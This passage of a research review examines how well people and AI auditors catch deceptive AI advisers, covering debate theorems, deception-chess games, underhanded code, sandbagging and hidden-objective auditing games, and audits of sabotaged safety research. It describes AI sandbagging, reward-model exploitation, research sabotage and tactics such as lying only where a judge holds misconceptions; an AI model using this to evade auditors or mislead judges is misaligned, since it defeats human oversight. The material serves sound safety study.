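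An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. In the 1,000-step argument, a change of 0.001 per step can take the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false, so ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that Alice claims most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. That majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. A dishonest Bob would therefore have to lower his estimate for each favourable study by 0.25 to bring the probability of her conclusion down to zero, so ρ is 4. Alice can easily show that such estimates are wrong.

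The condition excludes delicate arguments in which every step matters, and mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check formal versions of such arguments and using debate for messier evidence. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that combines many vague judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong. This is sensible, but it means the protocol still discards the true answer when the only argument for it is long and fragile. The protocol does stop the liar and still lets robust arguments succeed, as long as Alice also knows the answers to the subclaims she uses.

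The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs on the side of caution. But the guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, and the theorem allows Alice's remaining errors to all be of one kind. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error.

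### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up to that work, replaces the average with a guarantee for every question. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the result, and the debate continues on that one until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

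Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her, when no more than 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so if Bob checks one at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one. Bob doesn't have to know anything about the papers, only how the argument fits together. If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99, one false claim could overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument.

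Each round leads to a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so over *d* rounds Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least

1/ρ^*d*.

With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the chance of catching the lie in one debate is one in 1,024. About 3,070 repeated debates would raise that chance to 95%, even for an argument with 99 subclaims at each of five levels, which has about 9.5 billion endpoints. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training easier than under the earlier protocol, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. For stable arguments, this is the kind of guarantee needed to meet the "nearly every case" requirement.

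Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but no information about how those verdicts relate to one another. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, Bob and the judge must together check at least 900 of them for the protocol to be right 95% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound. Bob can do nearly all of that checking, as he does in doubly-efficient debate, but not if there are billions of steps. The pessimists can therefore cite a theorem too, since changing the rules of debate won't remove the need to check most steps of a long, fragile argument.

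One way around the limit is to assume more about human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single AI prove its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this method works only if the result holds despite errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a version of stability, and it is hard to see why people's opinions would meet the second.

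### When the human makes mistakes

These debate theorems treat human judgment as correct by definition, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human error. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover until the answers justify accepting a claim. Here the verifier is a person and the prover is a single AI, with no opponent to help the person.

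Their example is a conference organiser whose AI has written a timetable and claims that it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks requirements at random. One failure is enough to reject the timetable. Let *q* be the highest probability that a check, done properly, passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes a single check with a probability of at most

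1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

and passes *n* such checks with a probability of at most

[1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]^*n*.

The organiser decides in advance how small this number must be before accepting. The bound holds however the AI adapts its answers, if *q* and *c* are right.

For a timetable with 100 requirements, a single clash may break only one of them, so *q* is 0.99. If the organiser does each check properly 90% of the time, a false claim passes one check with a probability of up to 0.991, and it could pass 20 checks 83% of the time. The organiser would need 332 checks to get that below 5%, more than three times the number of requirements, because random draws repeat some requirements and the organiser makes mistakes.

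Longer reviews also put true claims at risk, because the organiser's mistakes can make a sound timetable fail. If the AI always answers adequately, the guaranteed probability that a true claim passes is *cⁿ*, which is 12% for 20 checks and practically zero for 332. To guarantee that a sound timetable passes 90% of the time and a bad one no more than 5%, the organiser could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks. Human error therefore worsens the dilemma over long arguments, because a judge who checks enough steps to catch the liar will probably reject the honest debater too.

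Short reviews can work when each check is likely to expose an error. A standard random test for whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly catches any wrong result at least half the time. If the person checking is as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, they will accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time after running five such tests, compared with 6.2% after redoing the whole calculation once.

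### Which assumptions researchers have tested

Several of these proofs assume that people can judge a small step correctly when they see it on its own, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably carry out the checks in their own protocol. Measuring an average success rate wouldn't be enough, because an AI might present accurate information in a way that makes a particular check harder.

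Stability is also largely untested outside worked examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not establish how often real questions have stable arguments that an AI can find. They say the central empirical question concerns training language models with rules like theirs.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the random checks that their theorem requires. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% of the time. This rose to 9% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should stay convincing. These rates are low, but Sonnet had not been trained to convince Haiku.

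On 513 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet gave its best answer to each. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false answers unchanged and only 25% of its true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's true answers and 37% of its false ones.

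## Contests in chess, code review and model audits

Contests give some evidence of how well real detectors do against someone who is trying to fool them, which theorems about debate can't provide. In a contest, one side hides something, the other side looks for it, and the organisers know the answer.

### A chess adviser who may want you to lose

Chess suits this kind of contest because programs play far better than any person and can identify bad advice after the game. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to practise for a future "oracle", a powerful AI that can only send and receive messages. A player gets one adviser who is much better at chess, and a random draw decides whether the adviser tries to make the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result. The odds are bad enough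 that always obeying would be worse than ignoring the advice.

At first, AIs would fill all four roles (the player, the friendly adviser, the hostile adviser and the opponent) and learn from a very large number of games. The player would pick a move before hearing any advice, then either keep it or switch, so researchers could see when the advice made a difference. Researchers would also learn how likely an adviser must be to be friendly before it is worth listening to. For a well-trained player, a threshold of 40% would be a worse result than one of 20%.

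The hostile adviser's job is hard because at some point it must recommend a bad move that looks good. If the opponent fails to punish the move, the player may see what was wrong with it and stop listening. If the adviser gives good advice first to build trust, the player could end up in such a strong position that they need no more advice. The friendly adviser's job is also hard, because the best moves in chess can look strange to people and a hostile adviser can say anything that a friendly one can. The friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player will trust.

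Miller and colleagues also warn that players sometimes do better by obeying an adviser blindly. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser, who knows which, has a 20% chance of being friendly. A player who guesses wins 10% of the time, while one who obeys wins 20% of the time without judging the advice. The same can happen in chess when the player would almost certainly lose alone.

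### Two games with lying advisers

Yudkowsky suggested a version for people in October 2023. A chess player would get advice from three experts, two of them liars, to see whether the player did better than without advice. He saw this as a test of whether people can use AIs they can't trust to do alignment research. An organiser who writes as Zane ran the first game within three weeks and described it in *Deception Chess* (2023).

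Alex, the player, was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and his three advisers were rated roughly 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam and Aphyer were the liars. Each adviser knew only his own role. Alex's opponent was a computer program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. The advisers discussed the game with Alex in a chat room for about two and a half hours, and Alex won. Afterward, he put a 70% probability on Aphyer being the honest adviser.

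Alex had mostly judged the moves instead of the advisers. One of the advisers had backed every move he made, and he took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good. He avoided risky positions even when the advisers recommended them. He said choosing among suggestions was much easier than thinking of good moves himself. Leike hopes the same will be true of alignment research.

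The liars did some damage. Adam proposed the move that became Alex's first big mistake, and Zane missed the reply that made it bad. Aphyer planned to give almost entirely honest advice, win Alex's trust and betray him later. He won that trust, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before Aphyer could use it. Miller and colleagues had foreseen this as one of the dangers for a hostile adviser.

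Aphyer's biggest contribution was helping Alex by accident. At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer thought it was the best move on the board, so he made up a worry that the queen would get trapped and suggested that Zane was plotting to help the computer. Alex played something safer. When they checked with a chess program afterwards, they found that the queen really could have been trapped and that Aphyer had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder.

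Honest advice was sometimes hard to believe. Late in the game, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but everyone was suspicious. He wondered afterwards whether he should have proposed moves that looked more innocent. One reader suggested that he could have named the best move, admitted that it looked suspicious, and offered a safer one. Adam, who was lying, kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was terrible, because an honest adviser wouldn't
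 give in to two people he knew might be lying.

In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess. His advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, whose ratings differ somewhat from the federation's, and the computer was weaker than in the first game. The advisers could no longer discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general strategy. Conor, the honest adviser, found it harder to justify his suggestions this way.

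The decisive moment came on move 22, when Blake, one of the liars, told Max to capture a rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook. He lost his queen as a result, and the game twelve moves later. Afterwards he said he was sure that Blake was lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Identifying the liar and making a good decision are evidently separate skills, since Max lost by taking the advice of someone he knew was a liar, and Alex had won despite trusting one.

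### How much can two games show?

Chess ratings make it possible to say roughly how informative Alex's win was. If an opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected share of the points (a win counts as one and a draw as half) is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Taking the middle of Zane's estimates, Alex was 400 points below the computer, so he could expect about 9% of the points on his own. The advisers were about 300 points above it and could expect about 85%. Now suppose that Alex had picked one adviser at random and obeyed him throughout, and that he always lost if he picked a liar. He would still have expected

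1/3 × 0.85 = 0.28,

or 28%, which is three times what he could expect alone. The game therefore fell into the range where blind obedience pays. A win is about three times as likely if Alex could sort good advice from bad as well as an adviser could than if he obeyed one of them blindly, so a single win is fairly weak evidence that he could. The ratings are guesses, and the computer threw away material more freely than its rating would suggest, which weakens the evidence further.

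Max's loss can't show that the liars made him worse off, because a beginner would nearly always lose to that computer. The record of the game is more useful, since a liar suggested the losing move and the honest adviser objected to it. One reader proposed a better test, in which the player faces an opponent they would normally beat. A loss caused by the advice would then count heavily against trusting such advisers.

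Readers also argued about whether the second game was a fair test. Max didn't know chess notation well, and at least once he played a different move from the one his advisers meant. Zane called this a confounder, along with the short time limit. The objection to this was that the experiment is supposed to include a person who is confused and in a hurry, because people who take advice from AI about alignment will make mistakes in algebra and programming too. Preventing such mistakes is part of an adviser's job, and the fear of liars could interfere with it, for example if an honest adviser thinks nobody will trust a suggestion to stop and review the notation. The reply was that someone who keeps misreading moves would lose even with three honest advisers, so the game would measure misreading rather than deception.

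Both sides have a point, but a single beginner with no comparison group can't settle the question. A better test would give some beginners three honest advisers and others one honest adviser and two liars. If the first group also lost, confusion would explain the losses. If it won, the objectors would be right that honest advisers can deal with confusion, and the difference between the groups would be the effect of the liars.

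Chess may also make the task too easy for honest advisers, because they can settle many disputes by playing out the moves. Zane banned test games between advisers because nobody can test an alignment plan somewhere safe before using it on Earth. But one reader pointed out that there is no clear line between a test game and an ordinary chess argument of the form "if you go there, I go here".

### Later versions of the chess test

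Richard Willis suggested testing single positions, which takes much less time than playing a whole game. In *AI debate* (2023), he wrote the parts of a truthful and a deceptive adviser for each of two positions and invited readers to choose between the advisers. For the first position, readers saw a finished debate. Of the five who answered, three preferred the deceptive adviser's move, including the strongest player, who had a federation rating of 2100. Willis admitted that the puzzle was a poor choice because the two moves were close in strength.

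The second position had a clear answer. The honest adviser's move kept an advantage worth about two pawns, and the liar's move gave the opponent the same advantage. One player, rated about 1450, questioned both advisers at length and even pretended he had decided to ignore them, to see how they would react. He still ended up about 75% confident in the liar.

He had asked the honest adviser several good questions, but none about the reply that refuted the liar's move, and the advisers could only answer questions. In a debate, the honest adviser would have raised that reply immediately. Willis thought this would have exposed the disagreement, though he wasn't sure whom the player would have believed. Another reader, rated about 1400, leaned towards the honest adviser in both positions because the liars recommended drastic moves without covering all the opponent's replies. That clue is sensible,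 but it depends on the liar being careless, and Willis was new to the role.

Zane also planned a series of puzzles and described their requirements in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*. Each would have one best move, which the advisers could nearly always find and the player could not. Most would depend on long-term judgment, because a player can check a short forced win too easily. Chris Land proposed a variant in which there might be no liars, which would show how much good advice a suspicious player rejects. But Zane later wrote that he never got beyond organising two games. He suggested automating the test by using language models in all five roles, with help from chess programs of different strengths.

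### Code written to look innocent

Scott Craver, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest, which ran several times between 2005 and 2015 and asked programmers to deceive reviewers. The organisers set an ordinary task and a harmful side effect, and entrants wrote a C program that did the task and had the side effect but looked innocent to anyone who read it. An entry was better if its flaw, once found, looked like an honest mistake. In 2015, the program was supposed to help arms inspectors check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead, but it had to give a false answer under certain conditions.

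The contest counts against the optimists' argument that a saboteur who wants a particular effect will struggle to get it past review. Contestants couldn't choose the effect, but some still got it past review. The winning programs were also short enough for a reviewer to read every line, yet the reviewer could still miss the harm.

The saboteur's preference for mistakes that look honest also matters, because if a reviewer finds a flaw that any tired programmer might have made, the developer will probably fix it and keep using the AI, which can then try again.

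We can't tell from the contest how often reviewers would be fooled, though. It published the winners, who were the best of a group of skilled volunteers, but not the share of entries that an ordinary reviewer would have caught. The judges also knew that every program they read was harmful. This makes the winners more impressive in one way, but it means that nobody had to find a few bad programs among thousands of good ones, as reviewers of real software must.

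### Finding what a model hides

In an auditing game, one team of researchers gives an AI model a hidden property and another team investigates the model without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, including by exploiting the reward models' flaws, and asked four teams to look for concerning behaviour and its cause. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth did not. It could talk to the model but had no access to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or its training data.

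This is good news for developers, who have both, and less good for outside auditors, who often have neither. But only one team had the restricted access, so its failure could have been bad luck. Every team was also examining a model that did have something hidden in it, so a team that suspected every model would have done well on that part of the task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous abilities. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were honest models that the red team had designed to look suspicious. To win,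 the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to any honest model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

In an easier practice game, reading and prompting the models had mostly worked, although one sandbagger went undetected. In the first of the final game's two phases, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three honest models. It therefore classified one model out of five correctly, while calling every model a sandbagger would have classified two correctly.

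The blue team relied too much on transcripts and prompting, and the honest models' harmless quirks misled it. Lie detectors that read the models' internal activations did better. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But some honest models also improved with training, so improvement didn't prove a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five correctly.

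Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging easier to remove than to detect, so for now they recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is useful when someone knows the right answers, but it wouldn't help much with a misleading argument about alignment, for which nobody has a correct example to train on. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than models that sandbag to pursue a goal of their own.

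The result can't be used to estimate how often auditors fail, because only one blue team took part and it saw ten models across both games, counting the practice one. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that reasons in writing about whether to sandbag. After the game, the two teams together tried several other techniques. Some looked promising, but by then everyone knew which models had been trained to underperform.

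### Sabotaged safety research

The most direct test of Leike's plan is to sabotage some alignment research and see whether reviewers notice. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. Earlier studies had often planted flaws in code from published papers, where an AI auditor might already know the true result. Here a human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, worked from scratch on ten new questions, first answering each honestly and then redoing the project with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion. This produced ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones.

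Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits. They had the final report, all the code and a log of the researcher's work, and they could rerun experiments with no limit on computing power. They could also use AI agents and received two AI-written audits. They had 90 minutes of working time per project and knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage.

At the end, the auditors gave a median probability of sabotage of 54% for the sabotaged projects and 40% for the honest ones. If we pick one audit of each kind at random, the sabotaged project will have received the higher probability 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the auditors were guessing. The uncertainty range for the 59% figure is 37% to 77%, so Shenoy and colleagues can't rule out that the auditors were guessing.

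If a project counts as suspicious whenever an auditor puts sabotage at 54% or more, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotage and accused 31% of the honest projects. Lowering the bar to 30% caught 82% but accused 73%. These numbers would make it hard to withdraw an AI at the first alarm. If audits of different projects were independent, the stricter bar would flag a saboteur at least once in five projects 97% of the time, but it would also flag an honest researcher

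1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84,

or 84% of the time.

Identifying what was wrong was even harder. The twelve sabotaged projects contained 33 separate flaws, 17 of them serious enough to distort the main conclusion. Auditors fully identified a flaw in 17% of their chances to find one and missed it completely in 74%. Nobody even partly identified 16 of the 33. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth partly did, but none of them found the other two serious ones. A developer who fixed the flaw they all noticed would have had good reason to feel reassured, but the project's main conclusion would still have been wrong.

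AI auditors did at least as well as people, even though they couldn't run experiments and didn't have the two AI-written audits.

| Auditor | Chance of rating a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74% | 26% |

Weaker models scored close to the human auditors or below them. The best models probably do have an advantage over the humans, but this is not certain because the study had only ten questions. Models and humans also caught different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, fully identified two flaws that no human had even partly found. Combining audits therefore helps. With half credit for a partly identified flaw, one human audit scored 21.9%, the best of two scored 33.9%, and the best of all three to six scored 47.0%.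 But those combined scores assume that somebody can pick the right diagnosis from among the wrong ones. That would be hard, because auditors often gave their correct guesses low confidence and listed mistaken ones beside them.

The saboteur had already done the honest version, so he or she knew the true result and could plan how to change it. This was a big advantage that an AI might lack, since it would have to predict the result. On the other hand, the saboteur had to attack every question. When Shenoy and colleagues looked at what happens if the saboteur chooses which experiments to attack, auditors identified even fewer flaws, as the pessimists would expect, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. All of the sabotage came from one person, so a different saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

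### What helped the detectors

The contests differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single difference, but some simple explanations of why detectors lose don't fit the results.

| Contest | Skill | What the detector could use | Time | What the detector knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, game 1 | Liars about 700 points stronger | Advisers' arguments | 2.5 hours | Two of three advisers were lying | Won, but trusted a liar |
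| Chess, game 2 | Beginner, with liars of about 1900 | Advisers' arguments | About 2 hours | Believed that one was lying, when two were | Lost |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Researchers on both sides | Transcripts, prompts and activations | 160 person-hours for five models | Any of the models could be sandbagging | One of five correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Researchers on both sides | The same, plus training | 80 more person-hours | The same | Two of five correct |
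| Shenoy and colleagues | Expert saboteur, auditors of mixed experience | Full record, AI help and new experiments | 90 minutes per project | Half of the projects were sabotaged | Little or no better than guessing |

A deceiver can win without the large skill advantage that pessimists about AI usually worry about. In the sandbagging game, both teams were small groups of researchers working on the same subject, and the detectors still lost badly. The chess results suggest that a larger skill gap hurts the judge, although two games are too few to measure the effect.

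Lack of time explains the chess blunder better than it explains the audit results. The sandbagging team had 32 person-hours per model in the first phase, more than twenty times what each research auditor had. In the research audits, the chance of ranking a sabotaged project above an honest one rose from 51% after 30 minutes to 56% after an hour and 59% at the end, but the study was too small to show whether the improvement was real or due to chance.

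Better access sometimes helped a lot. Access to weights or training data may have determined whether auditors found Anthropic's hidden objective, and only training exposed the sandbagger. But the research auditors had nearly full access and could run their own experiments, and they did no better than AIs that could only read. An experiment helps once an auditor has guessed what might be wrong. With sandbagging, the one obvious thing to test was whether the model could do better than it had. A research project can go wrong in hundreds of ways, so the auditors first had to think of the right one.

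All the detectors in the table were expecting deception, and this led to errors. Alex passed up a winning move, the sandbagging team accused every honest model in the first phase, and the research auditors accused nearly a third of the honest projects. Sabotage may be much rarer in real reviews. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged and auditors performed as they did in the study, about 1.6% of the projects they flagged at a 50% threshold would be sabotaged. A developer would have to investigate about sixty flagged projects to find one that was sabotaged, and would need auditors who could tell that the other fifty-nine were honest.

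## Experiments in which human judges hear an honest and a dishonest adviser

Since 2022, researchers have run larger experiments in which people hear both sides of a question and then choose an answer. These give some idea of how often a lie succeeds when somebody is there to refute it. The chess games also had an honest adviser but only two players, while the audits had more participants but nobody whose job was to answer the deceiver.

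### Two early failures

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used QuALITY, a collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used to study human feedback training. Fourteen hired writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three short extracts from the text. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer. They could always look through the text, and in some rounds they also saw the extracts, or the extracts and the arguments.

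With the story alone, workers were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Extracts raised accuracy to 72.3% to 74.0%. With both extracts and arguments, it was 67.7% to 71.7%, so the arguments didn't clearly help and may have done some harm. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had worked separately, so nobody pointed out the flaws in misleading arguments. Later that year, for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to rebut specific arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain.

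| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The team then changed the bonuses so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without the arguments. The arguments had no significant effect under either set of bonuses.

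This is a demanding comparison because the judges had the story and a selection of relevant passages from it, so the experiments tested whether arguments help judges who already have good evidence. Later experiments set an easier test by comparing two opposed advisers with a single adviser when the judge had no other source of evidence.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the questions came from the same collection, but the judge couldn't open the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers. Each could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, a single adviser with twice the space argued for the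 right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half.

Nineteen people from New York University filled all the roles, among them twelve members of its debate team. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Overall accuracy understates the difference, because half of the consultants were honest. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters, who always faced an honest opponent, won 16% of the time.

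Judges did less well on score, averaging −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, so even debate was only slightly better than not listening. Confident mistakes lower the score a lot, and judges made quite a few of them. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

Changes in who was debating may also have affected the comparison. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Michael and colleagues partly controlled for this, but with a p-value of 0.04, small differences between the groups could affect the result.

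Debate helped judges no more than consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of its 87 debates and 80% of its 76 consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used, and it was so unconvincing when it lied as a consultant that judges caught it 87% of the time.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the team kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a trial phase. Each of the 21 had 47 questions, and the final phase produced 953 judgments.

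| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, honest half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed debaters | 88% | 76% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the advisers (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions didn't make them more accurate in debates.

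The 28-point rise from 60% to 88% includes whatever people would have learned from quotations alone, because the 60% group had neither arguments nor quotations. The 2022 experiments suggest that this could be a lot. The ten-point gain over a single adviser better measures what an opponent adds, since the single adviser could also quote from the story.

Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test the effect of selecting drafts more strongly for persuasiveness. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the honest side improved more than the dishonest side, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Optimists about debate had predicted this pattern, though choosing among drafts applies much weaker pressure than training.

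### What verified quotations do for the judge

If the debaters could invent quotations, the dishonest one could make up a scene that supported the wrong answer. The honest one would say that no such scene existed, and a judge without the story could not tell who was right. Verified quotations, like 15 = 3 × 5 in the prime-counting game, give the judge something that neither side can fake. Khan and colleagues say their results hold only where debaters can offer evidence of this kind. They also warn that a more capable model may know things that no source it can cite confirms.

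A quotation can be genuine and still mislead, because the debater chooses which lines to show. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they notice that it matters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence when it was needed. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each protocol.

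Both experiments weakened the judge in one particular way, by withholding the story. People who can read the whole story at leisure answer the hard questions correctly at least 89% of the time. The judge in a debate is just as able and needs only to see the right paragraph. A judge overseeing a more capable AI may instead have trouble understanding what they see. The people who audited sabotaged research had nearly full access and still missed most of the flaws. Showing them the right line of code would have helped only if they could see why it was wrong.

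These experiments are also old by the standards of the field. GPT-4 lied clumsily in 2023, but we can't infer from that how well a current model would lie to the same judges.

### A newer test on science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest experiment, which replaced hidden stories with real subjects that most people know little about. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, but did not have experts check them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

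One pair of statements was about supersonic passenger flights. The true statement was that the United States banned them in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded early research and then decided they weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that you can't ban something that doesn't exist. The judges weren't allowed to look anything up, and the debaters couldn't verify quotations, so judges who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater sounded right.

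The team recruited people online and showed each of them a single debate or consultancy. Participants first chose between two general claims about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft do or don't exist. The team kept the numbers who chose the true and the false claim roughly equal. Participants then picked one of the two specific statements, read the debate or consultancy, and picked again.

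In the main debate condition, 38 of the 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Carro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests. More people started out wrong than right, so random switching would also have raised accuracy a little. But it would have produced only about three switches to the true statement for every two away from it. The actual ratio was nearly five to one, so the debates probably did help.

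Accuracy among the 80 people in the consultancy condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. People in the debate condition also became more confident, with some justification, going from 58 to 68.

The paper reports 507 participants spread over five experiments, so the main result depends on the 23 people in one group who changed their minds. With a sample of 92, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. We can be fairly sure that these judges did better after the debate than before it, but not that they did better than chance.

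### People who started with the wrong idea

Deception still worked best on people who had begun with the false general claim. Among these 45 people, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but 25 of them still sided with the liar. Accuracy among the other 47 rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is significant on its own after correction, because the groups are small.

If this difference is real, it is the kind of weakness an AI would learn to exploit in training. If an AI could guess which subjects its judge had misconceptions about and lied only about those, more than half of its lies would succeed.

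Using several judges doesn't fix this. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. Group accuracy went from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. If each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

At *p* = 0.576, this comes to 61%, so voting helps a little. But at *p* = 0.444, it is 42%, which is worse than a single judge. The experiment shows a similar split. Groups in which most members had started with the false claim were right 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for the other groups. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer didn't change their accuracy but made them more confident.

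### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

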